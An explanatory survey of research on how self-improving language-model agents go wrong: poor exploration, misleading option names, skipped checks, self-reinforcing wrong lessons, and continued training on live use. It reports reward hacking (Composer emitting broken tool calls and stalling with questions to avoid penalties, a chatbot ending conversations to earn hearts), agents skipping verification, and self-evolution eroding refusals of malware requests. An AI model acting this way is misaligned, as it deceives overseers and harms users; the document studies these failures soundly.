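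Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, tested a setting in which the model saw every option's loss after each round, so it had no need to explore. GPT-4 did well in most of these tests, with its regret growing more slowly than the number of rounds. It failed on two sequences. In one, two options took turns being the better one, and the losses were noisy. In the other, the larger loss always fell on the option GPT-4 favoured, so an agent could do well only by dividing its choices almost evenly.

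The summary that helped GPT-4 succeed in the button task could also make it perform worse. On a sequence where the better option alternated for a while and then stayed the same, GPT-4 had much higher regret with a summary than with the raw record, because totals leave out the order of events. Similarly, a summary of satisfaction rates may help the refund agent in an ordinary month but hide that one procedure has recently become slow.

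Park and colleagues proposed training models directly to reduce regret. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) reports that a follow-up study found this training can help a model adapt when it acts alone, while models without special training still struggle with simple decisions of this type. However, lower regret does not necessarily mean better exploration.

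In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen 2.5 models on bandit problems and then froze the weights, so during the tests the models could learn only from a summary in their context. One version learned from worked examples of the algorithm UCB, which adds a bonus to the average payoff of options it has rarely tried. Three others learned by reinforcement learning, each with a different reward: the payoff itself, a score based on regret, or a point for each choice that matched UCB's.

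The table gives results for the larger model with five options and 300 rounds. Greedy frequency is the share of rounds in which the agent chose the option with the best average so far.

| | Average reward | Greedy frequency | Suffix failures at round 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model before this training | 0.79 | 65.4% | 0.0% |
| Trained on examples of UCB | 1.05 | 95.5% | 6.2% |
| Rewarded with the payoff | 1.01 | 91.7% | 4.7% |
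| Rewarded for low regret | 1.01 | 95.8% | 6.2% |
| Rewarded for matching UCB | 1.05 | 97.0% | 9.4% |
| UCB itself | 1.04 | 95.4% | 4.7% |
| Always the best average so far | 1.01 | 98.3% | 25.0% |

All four trained versions earned more than the original model, but all four sometimes abandoned the best option, which the original never did. The original also explored poorly. In about a third of rounds, it still chose options that looked worse, which protected it from suffix failures but greatly reduced its earnings. Each percentage comes from 64 runs, so 9.4% is six runs and 4.7% is three. That is too few to show that the trained models were worse than UCB, but the pattern fits how the model rewarded for matching UCB explained its choices.

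UCB scores an option as its average plus a bonus of C × √(ln t ÷ N), where t is the round, N is the number of times it has tried the option, and C is a constant. For an option tried twice, with C = 0.5, the bonus is 0.70 at round 50 and 0.84 at round 300. The bonus keeps growing while the option goes untried, until the algorithm tries it again. In 98% of its written reasoning, the trained model used √(ln(N + 1) ÷ N) instead, which doesn't depend on the round. With the same constant, the bonus is 0.37 at both rounds, so an option that has fallen behind may never be tried again.

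The training barely penalized the model for dropping the correct formula. Late in a run, UCB itself nearly always chooses the option with the best average, so a model can get most of the reward for imitation by doing the same. At the refund desk, a model trained this way would probably please more customers on average than the original, but in a few shops it would settle permanently on the wrong procedure.

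### Names that mislead

A bandit algorithm identifies its options only by number, but a language model also reads their names. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) measured the effect of those names over ten turns, using three options that gave an average of 75, 50 and 25 points per turn. In the main version the rewards never varied, so one try of each option showed what it would always give. A learner that tries each option once and then keeps to the best loses 25 + 50 = 75 points, compared with a maximum of 500 for always choosing the worst. Its regret on a scale from 0 to 1 is therefore 0.15, the same as a standard version of UCB scored.

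In one scenario the model recommended clothes to shoppers. The options were named with random strings, with labels such as "Highest Reward" and "Lowest Reward", or with garments, which the model could compare with a description of the weather. The labels and garments either matched the actual rewards or had the best and worst options swapped.

| Regret, from 0 to 1 | Random strings | Rank labels, correct | Rank labels, swapped | Garments, as expected | Garments, swapped |
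|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.86 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 0.47 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.56 |

With helpful names, Qwen and OLMo did better than the algorithm because they hardly explored. With swapped labels, the same habit led to very poor results. OLMo chose the option labelled as the highest on all ten turns of all ten runs, so it always received the lowest payment and got no evidence that the others paid more. It also did badly with random strings because it mostly stayed with whichever option it tried first.

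The agents could have discovered the error by trying another option once, but a payment of 25 points gave them no reason to. Austin and colleagues then lowered every payment by 100 points, which left the differences between options unchanged. With swapped labels, Qwen's regret fell from 0.90 to 0.15 and OLMo's from 1.00 to 0.38. This is probably because positive numbers in the models' training text usually mean that things are going well, while negative numbers mean that something is wrong. A refund agent that sees "70% satisfied" may likewise settle for it if 70% sounds good, even though 90% is possible.

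An attractive name such as "fast-track resolution" can mislead every copy of the agent in the same direction, whereas luck in the first trial varies from shop to shop. Names are also often useful, and a major reason to use a language model is that it starts with some idea of what they mean. However, a good score on sensibly named options does not show whether the agent learned from the results or just read the labels. Running the agent in a simulation with the names swapped or replaced by random strings would distinguish the two.

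Austin and colleagues ran each condition only ten times and limited Qwen and OLMo to 150 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning before each choice. Gemini had no such limit, and the names misled it much less. It did worst with the garments, where it had to take the weather into account, so stronger models may still rely on names when a task is harder to work out.

### Skipped checks

Mirtaheri and colleagues, at Apple and UC San Diego, ran the model Qwen3.5-9B on 109 tasks in four environments: 22 issues in one code library, 21 file-management jobs in a simulated set of apps, 22 measurements in a simulated laboratory, and 44 faulty queries to one financial database. Tasks in the same environment have much in common, such as the layout of the database, so experience with one can help with the next. The researchers gave agents the tasks in five different orders and counted only the attempts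 an agent made before learning anything from the task itself.

The comparison covers 14 ways of adapting and a stateless baseline. Four use only the context, where the agent sees earlier attempts replayed as conversations. They differ in whether a full context drops its oldest attempts or stops adding new ones, and in whether it includes failed attempts or only successful ones. Two methods change only the weights. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, makes the actions in an attempt more likely if the attempt scored above its batch's average. SDPO trains the model to respond as it would after seeing a successful attempt or the feedback. The other eight combine a context method with GRPO or SDPO.

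This table gives success rates in percent. The context rows use the method with the highest average, which keeps only successful attempts and stops adding them once the context is full.

| | Code | Apps | Laboratory | Database | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 13.4 | 57.7 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
| SDPO only | 16.8 | 44.8 | 19.2 | 27.8 | 27.1 |
| GRPO only | 21.8 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
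| Context only | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 |
| Context and SDPO | 35.2 | 76.8 | 50.2 | 30.6 | 48.2 |
| Context and GRPO | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 51.6 |

Learning in context brought most of the gain. GRPO added another 2.2 points, which is not much more than the margin of error, although it raised the mean with all four context methods, in one case by 6.3 points. Contexts that included failed attempts did worse on average than contexts with only successes.

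The agents with experience also took fewer steps to gather information. In the apps, they almost stopped looking up the documentation, because the earlier attempts in their context already showed how to call each function. In the laboratory, they used fewer turns to survey the rooms. Learning should produce both of these changes. In the database tasks, though, the agents increasingly submitted a corrected query without first running any query. On the last task of one sequence, the agent without memory queried the database before submitting in all 16 attempts, while the agent with experience never did.

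Skipping a lookup the agent no longer needs and skipping one it still needs can look alike in a log, because both reduce the number of steps. A refund agent with fifty claims in its context doesn't need to open the returns policy each time, because the policy is the same for everyone. It still needs to look up what each customer has already received. If it skips both steps, it will work faster but pay some customers twice.

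The success rate can rise alongside this new kind of error because an attempt can end with a correct answer, a wrong answer, or the agent running out of turns. With experience, agents left far fewer attempts unfinished, and on the code and database tasks they submitted both more correct answers and more wrong ones. Suppose that out of 100 claims, an agent without memory settles 30 correctly and 10 wrongly and leaves 60 unfinished, while an experienced agent settles 50 correctly and 30 wrongly and leaves 20 unfinished. Success has risen from 30% to 50%, but the share of settled claims that are right has fallen from 75% to 62.5%. If unfinished claims go to a human at little cost, and a wrong settlement does as much harm as a correct one does good, the two agents are equally useful. If a wrong settlement does more harm than that, the agent without memory is more useful.

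A success rate can also hide careless work that happens to end well. One laboratory task was to melt some chocolate, measure its melting point, and pick a box according to whether the result was above or below −10°C. Four agents measured 10, 54, 161 and 33°C. All four passed because every reading was above −10°C, so they all picked the same box.

Adding GRPO restored many of the checks but not the unnecessary lookups. Database agents returned to running queries before they submitted. App agents more often inspected the result of their last change, and coding agents more often repeated the same test before and after an edit. One task was to split a $119 electricity bill among four people. An agent with experience alone asked each roommate for $31.25 and submitted at once, while one also trained with GRPO asked for the correct $29.75 and read the requests back before submitting. The first kind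 of agent succeeded in 10 of 16 attempts, and the second in all 16.

Mirtaheri and colleagues suggest that GRPO corrects habits that the context encourages but the current task does not reward. If the attempts in a batch that check their work succeed more often, training makes checking more likely. SDPO may lack this effect because its training signal comes from the same model with extra material in its context, so it can pass on the same shortcuts. They present this as a hypothesis, and in some of their examples more checking did not go with more success. On one database task, agents with context and GRPO queried in every attempt and passed 2 of 16, while agents with context and SDPO never queried and passed 6. A query helps only if the agent recognises from the result that something is wrong. The study also covers only one fairly small model.

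### Remedies and their limits

The easiest remedy is to change the instructions. Sasso, Conserva and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploration with Foundation Models* that older models had lower regret when the prompt asked them to find out which option was best, rather than just choose it. With this wording, GPT-4 performed about as well as standard algorithms when two options differed by 40 percentage points or more, but it struggled when they differed by 20. Many real refund procedures probably differ by less than that.

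Instructions also reduced losses from misleading names, but could increase losses when the names were accurate. With swapped rank labels in the clothing scenario, Qwen lost 447.5 of a possible 500 points. A warning that names may mislead reduced this to 390, and adding an instruction to explore reduced it to 95. When the labels were correct, the warning and instruction together raised the loss from 5 points to 82.5. Austin and colleagues found that the size of these effects varied widely between models and scenarios, so operators would have to test the wording on their own agent.

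DORA Explorer changes how the agent selects an action and needs no training. Raising a model's temperature, the usual way to get more varied output, varies individual words and may only rephrase the same action. With DORA, the model first decides whether to explore. If it decides to, it lists up to 20 possible actions, and the software removes those the agent has already tried in the same situation. The software then scores each remaining action by the probability the model assigns to its wording, with a penalty if some words are much less probable than others. It draws one of these actions at random, and a parameter controls how strongly the draw favours high scores.

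Gurjar and colleagues tested DORA on bandits, in a version that explores widely at first and then less and less. With the five buttons and the small model Llama-3.1 8B, DORA cut the suffix failure rate at the halfway point from 90% at a temperature of zero to 0%. Cumulative regret over 500 rounds fell from 90.0 to 28.7, though UCB did better, at 17.6. Just raising the temperature to 1.5 also eliminated the suffix failures, with a regret of 34.6, so DORA's advantage over plain randomness was modest on this test.

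The advantage was clearer in text games, where a high temperature mostly produced nonsense. In a cooking game, the same model scored 50% of the available points with DORA and 41% with an ordinary prompt, and it repeated an action in an unchanged situation 185 times instead of 612. In two harder sets of games, the model scored below 3% with or without DORA, because exploring more does not help an agent that cannot do the task. DORA also used about twice as many tokens as prompting the model to explore, and it needs access to the model's word probabilities, which most commercial models do not provide. DORA scores an action by how probable its wording is to the model and ignores the action's possible consequences, which matter little in a cooking game but a great deal when the untried action is a payment.

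A shop can avoid the problem for a simple choice between refund procedures by letting an ordinary bandit algorithm choose the procedure and having the language model carry it out. The procedures' names don't affect the algorithm's choices, and it reliably retries neglected options. This works less well when the right procedure depends on the details of the claim, because there are then only a few results per procedure for each kind of claim. The harness can prevent skipped checks by blocking a payment until the agent has opened the customer's refund history. This guarantees that the history is in the agent's context when it decides, but the agent may still fail to subtract the earlier refunds.

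## Mistakes from self-written memory, skills and tools

An agent loses what it learned in its context when that context is cleared, so it has to write down anything it needs later. Most self-improving agents do this in a loop. The agent attempts a task, sees the result, and writes and stores a lesson from the attempt. On a later task, its software searches for stored lessons that look relevant and adds them to the prompt. The agent acts on them, then uses the record of that attempt to write the next lesson.

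An agent can infer general rules, or lessons, from records of what it did and what happened. A lesson can be false even if every record behind it is accurate, because it also applies to tasks the agent has not seen yet. The skills and tools an agent writes for itself can be wrong for the same reason. For example, a tool that unpacks archives depends on an assumption about which archives are safe to unpack.

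### How a wrong lesson comes to look right

Suppose the shop's agent can pay refunds by card or by bank transfer. Card refunds go through 84% of the time and transfers 60%, but the agent doesn't know this. One card refund fails because a server is briefly down, and the agent notes that card refunds time out and that it should use bank transfers. It pays the next 50 refunds by transfer, and 30 go through. When it later searches its recent successes for a pattern, all 30 are bank transfers, so it writes a new lesson that transfers work. About 42 of the 50 would have gone through by card, but the agent can't learn this from its records because it had stopped using cards.

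An agent that drops the best of five buttons after an unlucky press is stuck in the same way, but a written lesson is worse because any other copy of the agent that shares the memory will also stop using cards. Deleting the original note may not help, because the agent can infer the same rule again from the newer lesson and the 50 records.

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this "error reproduction". An error in an old lesson shapes the agent's actions, and the agent then writes the same error into a new lesson based on the records of those actions. They traced lessons back to the older ones that were in the agent's context when it produced those records. They marked a lesson as suspect if the agent's success rate was at least five percentage points lower on test tasks where it retrieved the lesson than on the other test tasks. In most of six settings,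 lessons with a suspect ancestor were suspect more often than other lessons, by up to 55 percentage points. This is weak evidence for error reproduction. Some lessons may look suspect only because the agent retrieves them on hard tasks, and it tends to retrieve related lessons on the same tasks.

Another of their experiments gives better evidence that storing lessons can do harm. Agents went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks, then faced new tasks with their memory frozen. Both versions of the agent could use past records to write guidance for the current task. One version discarded the guidance afterwards, and the other stored it for later tasks. The table shows success rates in percent on household tasks in a text-based simulation and on purchases in a simulated web shop.

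| | Guidance discarded | Guidance stored |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, household | 54.7 | 26.7 |
| Llama-4-Scout, shopping | 46.3 | 34.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household | 96.0 | 92.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 54.0 | 47.3 |

Llama-4-Scout solved 29.3% of the household tasks with no memory, so guidance stored from 500 training tasks left it no better off. We can't tell from the experiment how much of the loss came from errors reproducing, because old guidance can also mislead the agent directly or take up prompt space that more useful records could have filled.

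### Lessons from bad luck

The trouble with card refunds began with a chance failure. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) measured how often such a failure misleads language models. The study used 256 invented office tasks, such as exporting sales records, each with two tools that differed only in reliability. A log showed that the better tool had succeeded in 80% to 93% of its past runs and the worse one in 50% to 70%. In a scripted previous run, an agent chose the better tool because of its record, and the tool failed with a temporary error. A model wrote a lesson from this run, following the instructions of the ReasoningBank memory system. A fresh session of the same model then saw the log, the previous result and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run.

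When one tool has a much better record than another, one more failure is hardly a reason to switch. In one example, the log lists 202 successes in 240 runs for the better tool and 145 in 240 for the other. One more failure lowers the better tool's success rate from 84.2% to 83.8%, still well above the other tool's 60.4%.

The 11 models nevertheless chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time on average when they read the lesson, compared with 0.4% when they read an irrelevant note alongside the same log and the same reported failure. The lesson contained no information about the tools that the models could not already see. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never made the mistake, and six other models made most of the errors. The next table shows the results as percentages. Its last two columns show the effect of changing the instructions for writing lessons.

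| Worse tool chosen after a chance failure | Standard lesson | Irrelevant note | Writer told to judge the decision, not the result | Same instructions after success and failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 models | 11.6 | 0.4 | 7.5 | 3.1 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1 | 4.3 | 33.1 | 6.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7 | 0.0 | 16.0 | 3.1 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9 | 0.0 | 18.4 | 15.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
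| Kimi K3 | 12.5 | 0.0 | 10.5 | 0.4 |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 6.3 |

The instructions for writing lessons may be partly responsible. After a failure, ReasoningBank asks the model why the attempt failed and how to prevent it next time, which assumes that the agent did something wrong. The version in the last column uses one set of instructions for all results and lets the model reply that nothing needs to change. In some cases, the agent reading the lesson may be at fault. Several lessons advised switching tools if an error occurred during a run, but the agent in the next session switched before it had seen any error.

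Not every switch was clearly a mistake. The lesson's effect was about 4 percentage points in the half of the logs that stated that failures were independent, one-off events. It was 18 points in the other half, where a reader could reasonably have suspected a continuing fault. The evidence for the improved instructions is also limited, because Nakayashiki tested them only with failures that did not indicate a continuing fault. An agent that ignores every failure would be slow to notice a broken tool.

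Good luck did much less damage than bad luck. After a lucky success with the worse tool, models chose that tool again 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant note. The log clearly showed that the other tool was better, which may have kept models from following the lesson. The service agent that began handing out refunds after one high rating may have had no comparable record to check its lesson against.

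Tests for memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants false notes, could miss this weakness. Nakayashiki also planted a bare instruction to use the worse tool. Kimi K3 never obeyed it and Grok 4.7 did so in 4 of 1,024 answers, yet lessons they had written themselves misled both models. The study covers a single lesson that a model reads once, so it does not show how the effect builds up over many rounds.

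### Good lessons that reach too far

A lesson can be correct for the case it came from but wrong for similar ones. For example, "Accept December returns for up to 60 days" is correct for orders placed in December. An agent that reads it as covering any return made in December will also accept an October order returned 45 days after it was placed, even though the usual limit is 30.

In *When Should Agents Remember?*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) added one lesson at a time to an agent's memory and measured how its scores changed on variations of the original task, new tasks that called for the same lesson, lookalike tasks that did not, and tasks the agent had already solved. Many lessons helped on the new tasks that called for them but lowered its scores on the lookalikes. Broad lessons without stated conditions did more harm than specific ones, both on lookalikes and on tasks already solved.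 When the agent stored one lesson after another, errors accumulated, especially if it kept every lesson that improved its score on the original task. Improvement on the original task is therefore not a reliable test of whether an agent should keep a lesson.

One lesson, drawn from a request to reschedule a meeting, was to edit the existing calendar entry instead of creating a new one. This is good advice for moving a meeting, but the agent also followed it when the user wanted a second meeting, a cancellation or just a different reminder. Tang and colleagues found that adding a condition could often repair such lessons while keeping much of their benefit.

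### Misevolution

Self-improvement can also make an agent less safe, even as the agent gets better at its job. Shao and colleagues use the word "misevolution" for this and other harmful changes that result from an agent's own self-improvement. It can happen without an attacker, even when the agent learns from harmless tasks. They studied how it happens through changes to the agent's model weights, memory, tools and workflow (the arrangement of steps and model calls that produces an answer).

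For the memory route, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds fixing ordinary software bugs and writing down strategies. The agent then received requests for malicious code, with and without those strategies in its context. For the workflow route, software spent 20 rounds searching for the arrangement of model calls that solved the most programming exercises. The best arrangement had the model write three answers and select one. The table gives the results in percent and the effect of adding a simple warning to the prompt.

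| | Before | After | After, with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: agent refuses | 99.4 | 54.4 | 66.9 |
| Memory: harmful request succeeds | 0.6 | 20.6 | 13.1 |
| Workflow: agent refuses | 36.3 | 5.6 | 13.1 |
| Workflow: harmful request succeeds | 54.4 | 83.1 | 77.5 |

The new workflow's selection step tended to choose the most detailed answer. This is sensible for programming exercises, but when the request is for malware, the most detailed answer can be the most harmful. In one case, the step rejected a version that only printed a pretend message and chose one that would have contacted an attacker's server. Nothing about the workflow looks dangerous, so an operator who reviewed it without running harmful requests through it would probably have approved it.

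The cause is less clear for memory. The comparison was with an empty context, so any long stretch of coding advice might have had the same effect as these particular lessons. The warning, which told the agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself, also lowered the average share of unsafe responses from 71.8% to 51.4% in the 40 written cases where agents had repeated whatever scored well before.

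Tools can be unsafe from the moment the agent writes them. Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of similar tasks. In one pair, the agent first had to unpack a harmless archive and could save a tool for doing so. The second archive might contain a file path designed to reach outside its folder, for example to the system's password file. Across eight models, agents handled the second task in a pair unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average, ranging from 56% to 76%. The study has no comparison figure from before the agents saved tools, and an agent that wrote fresh code for the second task might have made the same mistake. But a mistake in a saved tool can recur each time the agent uses it.

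Agents were even worse at vetting other people's tools. Shao and colleagues made 371 samples by hiding malicious code in popular software projects, then asked agents to turn the samples into tools. The most cautious of six models refused 7.3% of the time. An explicit instruction to check for safety raised this to 69.0%.

All the models that updated their weights by training on data they had generated became less safe. Shao and colleagues followed two models over 200 training steps and found a gradual decline, unlike the service agent's sudden collapse. All these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates may not hold for current ones.

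### Testing a change before keeping it

Warnings leave the bad lesson in the store. A stricter approach is to test each lesson first and store only those that pass. Moll, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *GRASP*, do this for a small library of written skills:

1. The agent attempts a batch of 48 training tasks, and a model groups the failures by cause.
2. A model proposes up to four edits to the library, each of which adds, changes or removes a skill.
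3. The agent repeats up to 36 earlier tasks, half of which it had failed and half of which it had solved. It does so once with the current library and once with each edited version.
4. The software adopts the best edit that passes the acceptance gate. If none passes, the library stays as it is.

Let F be the number of previously failed tasks that the agent now solves, and R the number of previously solved tasks that it now fails. F₀ and R₀ are the same counts for the current library. They need not be zero, because an agent can get a different result on a second try. An edit passes if

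(F − F₀) − (R − R₀) > 0 and R ≤ R₀.

The first condition requires a net improvement. The second, the regression budget, allows no increase in R, the number of failures on tasks the agent used to solve. Suppose F₀ = 3 and R₀ = 2. An edit with F = 9 and R = 3 has a net gain of five tasks, but GRASP rejects it because R has risen. An edit with F = 6 and R = 2 has a net gain of only three tasks, but it passes because R has not risen.

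Moll and colleagues tested GRASP on MedAgentBench, where agents look up and update simulated patient records. GRASP raised the success rate of gpt-oss-120b from 40.6% to 88.8%, while the best of five other self-improvement methods reached 67.8%. Without GRASP's validation steps, the agent did no better with skills it had written than with no skills. The benchmark checks that the agent follows the record system's procedures but doesn't assess whether its decisions are good for patients.

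The testing takes about 3.7 times as many model calls during training as the simplest memory methods. The finished library offsets some of this extra computation later because it adds less text to the context. It averages five skills and 5,600 tokens, while the methods that store memories or large skill collections add 34,000 to 53,000 tokens.

The gate can still admit harmful edits. The budget counts only how many tasks fail, so an edit that fixes one old task and breaks another leaves R unchanged. GRASP prompts the model to narrow an edit that breaks something, but keeps the original edit unless the revision scores higher. Rare damage is also easy to miss. If an edit breaks 5% of the tasks the agent used to solve, the 18-task test has about a 40% chance (0.95¹⁸) of including none of them.

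The gate also does not protect against losses on kinds of task that the test leaves out. On unfamiliar task types in a second version of the benchmark, gpt-oss-120b improved from 75.2% to 86.0% with GRASP, but DeepSeek V4 Flash fell from 83.6% to 67.0%, with large differences between runs. GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1 each lost two or three points.

### Trying to refute a lesson

GRASP draws its test tasks from whatever the agent has recently done, while Tang and colleagues choose tasks likely to expose flaws in the lesson being tested. The agent must first state when the lesson applies, what to do differently, what effect to expect and how to check it. The software then tries the lesson on 8 tasks where it should help, 16 possible counterexamples (including borderline cases and lookalikes) and 16 tasks the agent already solves.

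The agent stores the lesson only if it raises the average score on the first group by at least 3 percentage points, fails on no more than 5% of the counterexamples, and lowers the average score on the solved tasks by no more than 1 point. With 16 counterexamples, a single failure is 6.25%, so in practice the lesson must pass all of them. If it helps but fails in a recognisable type of case, the software narrows the condition for applying it once and tests it again. The calendar lesson failed on 3 of the 16 counterexamples. The narrower version applies only when the user wants to change the time of an event and exactly one existing event matches. It failed on none, and its benefit fell from 10.4 to 7.6 points.

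In one run, the gate accepted 104 of 380 candidate lessons. It rejected another 101 that had helped enough on the target tasks but failed on an average of 22.8% of the counterexamples. An agent that stored every lesson that seemed to work would have kept those 101 as well.

Of the lessons that passed, 3.6% still did harm on separate test tasks. The share was 10.6% without the counterexamples, and 9.4% when a language model judged the results instead of an automatic check. With only 16 counterexamples, a lesson that fails on 10% of such cases has an 18.5% chance of passing them all. It would take 59 without a failure to be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below 5%. Tang and colleagues prove a guarantee for a stricter gate that allows for this uncertainty, but 16 counterexamples are too few to satisfy that gate at the 5% limit. Their system therefore keeps monitoring stored lessons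 and retires those that repeatedly fail to have the expected effect.

The method needs up to 40 test tasks for every lesson, each run with and without the lesson in memory, and the agent may propose three lessons after a single task. The method also needs an automatic way to tell success from failure. A shop can easily check whether a refund reached the right account, but not whether an exception for a loyal customer was fair.

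### Keeping the records and discarding the lessons

Wang and colleagues avoid having to choose which lessons to store by storing none. Their method, Anti-Persistence, keeps only records of past attempts, the results, and a log of how the agent used its experience each time. For a new task, the software retrieves up to about five similar records. It may show them to the agent as they are, or have a model turn them into useful actions, an overall plan or a list of mistakes to avoid. After the task, it deletes this guidance and keeps the new record.

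A bandit algorithm chooses among these four ways of using the records. It looks up as many as ten similar tasks in the log and gives each way a score:

average past reward + 0.5 × √(ln n ÷ m)

where n is the number of similar tasks it found and m is how many of them used that way. More similar and more recent tasks count for more in the average, and each extra model call to write guidance costs 0.05. The second term works like UCB's bonus. Early on, and for a tenth of later tasks, separate rules make the software try the options regardless of their scores.

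Across three models and three sets of tasks, agents with Anti-Persistence succeeded on 59.9% of new tasks on average. The average was 53.5% for agents that retrieved only raw records, 49.0% for those with only stored lessons, and 49.3% for those with both. Although the Anti-Persistence agents wrote guidance afresh each time, they averaged 9.3 model calls per task, compared with 9.5 for raw records and 10.2 for stored lessons, partly because they sometimes needed fewer steps. The number of calls is only a rough measure of computation, because some calls are much longer than others.

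An error can still return through the records. Even if the refund agent deletes its advice against cards after every task, its memory will fill up with bank transfers, and it may reach the same conclusion each time it reads them. Deleting a sound lesson also wastes effort, because the agent has to work it out again. In a test with 30 tasks involving everyday apps, correct skills that Wang and colleagues supplied in advance raised success from 23% to 40%, while incorrect ones lowered it to 20%.

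In the web shop, having another model screen each new skill raised the success rate of agents that relied on stored lessons from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding the same screened skills to Anti-Persistence lowered its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%.

*Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Allard, Teinturier and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite pattern on Gaia2, a test in which agents use simulated phone apps. Agents with stored lessons succeeded on 56.1% of tasks, compared with 48.3% for agents without memory and 46.4% for agents with raw records. The new tasks used the same apps as the training tasks but different contacts, files and appointments, so much of the detail in the old records was probably useless. The agents also wrote each lesson from a single attempt at a training task, while Wang and colleagues ran ten rounds of learning, which gives errors more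 time to build up.

Even on Gaia2, more lessons were not always better. When the software picked lessons at random, performance peaked at about 40 to 60 lessons and then declined. Choosing 20 relevant lessons worked better than any random selection. Lessons from failed attempts helped most. Agents that used only those had a success rate of 58.9%, compared with 49.9% for agents that used only lessons from successes. An operator who stops an agent from learning from its failures, because some are due to bad luck, could therefore lose the most useful lessons.

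## Mistakes from continued training on live use

A false note misleads only the agents that read it, but training changes the weights, which the model uses for every task. A lesson learned in training, good or bad, can therefore affect the model's behavior without being retrieved. In tests by Mirtaheri and colleagues, agents with experience in their context began to skip checks, and GRPO training restored those checks.

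Developers mostly train models on practice tasks, but some also train them on what real users do. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain why in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*: a company can simulate a programmer's computer quite faithfully, but not the programmer who directs the agent and judges its work.

### A new version every five hours

Cursor, the company that published this post in March 2026, makes a code editor with a built-in agent. The agent can run on Cursor's own model, Composer, which the company trains on its customers' work in a repeating cycle:

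1. The editor records how users respond to the current version, and Cursor collects billions of tokens of these interactions.
2. Software converts the responses into rewards.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts all the weights, so that behaviour with a high reward becomes more likely.
4. Cursor runs the new version on its test suites to look for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new checkpoint, meaning a saved copy of the weights.

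The cycle takes about five hours, so users may get several new versions in a day. Because the cycle is short, the rewards come from the version being trained or one very close to it. Training on older data is more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. The rewards are also noisy, so each update needs a large batch of interactions.

Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which compares results from users given different versions. It reports that edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and response times fell by 10.3%. These are the vendor's own figures, published without sample sizes or margins of error.

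### Two ways to avoid a penalty

Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing the job better. Cursor describes two cases of it but gives no reward values, so suppose an edit earns +1 if the user keeps it and −1 if the user rejects it.

Composer reads files and runs programs through tool calls, which are commands in a fixed format. Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained an invalid call, and Composer came to produce broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. For example, if an edit gets a reward of 1 when the user keeps it and −1 otherwise, an attempt with a 20% chance of success has an expected reward of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. A broken call is better because its reward is effectively zero. When the chance of success is 90%, an attempt has an expected reward of 0.8, so a broken call is worse.

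Training could encourage broken calls even though they were missing from the training data, probably because the probabilities of all possible outputs must add up to one. When training makes failed attempts less likely, the other outputs become more likely, and no training example discouraged the broken calls. Suppose Composer broke the call on 2% of hard tasks, and each update halved the odds of a real attempt. After five updates, which could take little more than a day, it would break the call on about 40% of hard tasks. Cursor fixed the fault by counting broken calls as failures. In the example, a broken call then earns −1, which is worse than trying.

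Composer also began to ask clarifying questions to put off risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so that part could not penalise a reply without an edit. With the same invented values, a question scores 0, which is better than the expected score of any edit that the user is more likely to reject than keep. If the edit is still risky after the user answers, another question also scores 0. Cursor says that a quirk of its reward function kept this incentive from ever reversing, and that the rate of edits would have dropped steeply without intervention.

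Questions are harder to penalise than broken calls, because a good agent asks when a request is ambiguous. A penalty of, say, 0.3 per question would make Composer attempt any edit with at least a 35% chance of success, even when asking would be wiser. Cursor says only that it noticed the falling edit rate through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise it. A refund agent could similarly learn to avoid decisions by passing claims to a human if the shop scored only the decisions it made.

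Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely to occur but also more likely to be caught, because real users want their work done and will object. That holds if users' objections affect the reward. In Cursor's case they did not, at least not strongly enough, and staff had to find and fix the flaws in the reward themselves. Users may also like behaviour that is bad for them, and so not object to it.

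### When users reward the wrong thing

Users of Meta's chatbot can put a heart on a message, and do so for about one message in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict these hearts. They then trained new versions of the chatbot using the model's predictions as one reward, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They tested three versions on real users, with at least a million prompts per version.

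| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts, compared with no weight | Helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase was from 100 to 128 hearts per 100,000 messages. Training for hearts also led the third version to sometimes end conversations for no reason and to say goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish. Users often give a heart at the end of a conversation, so training messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have one, and the chatbot learned to say goodbye without first having a good conversation.

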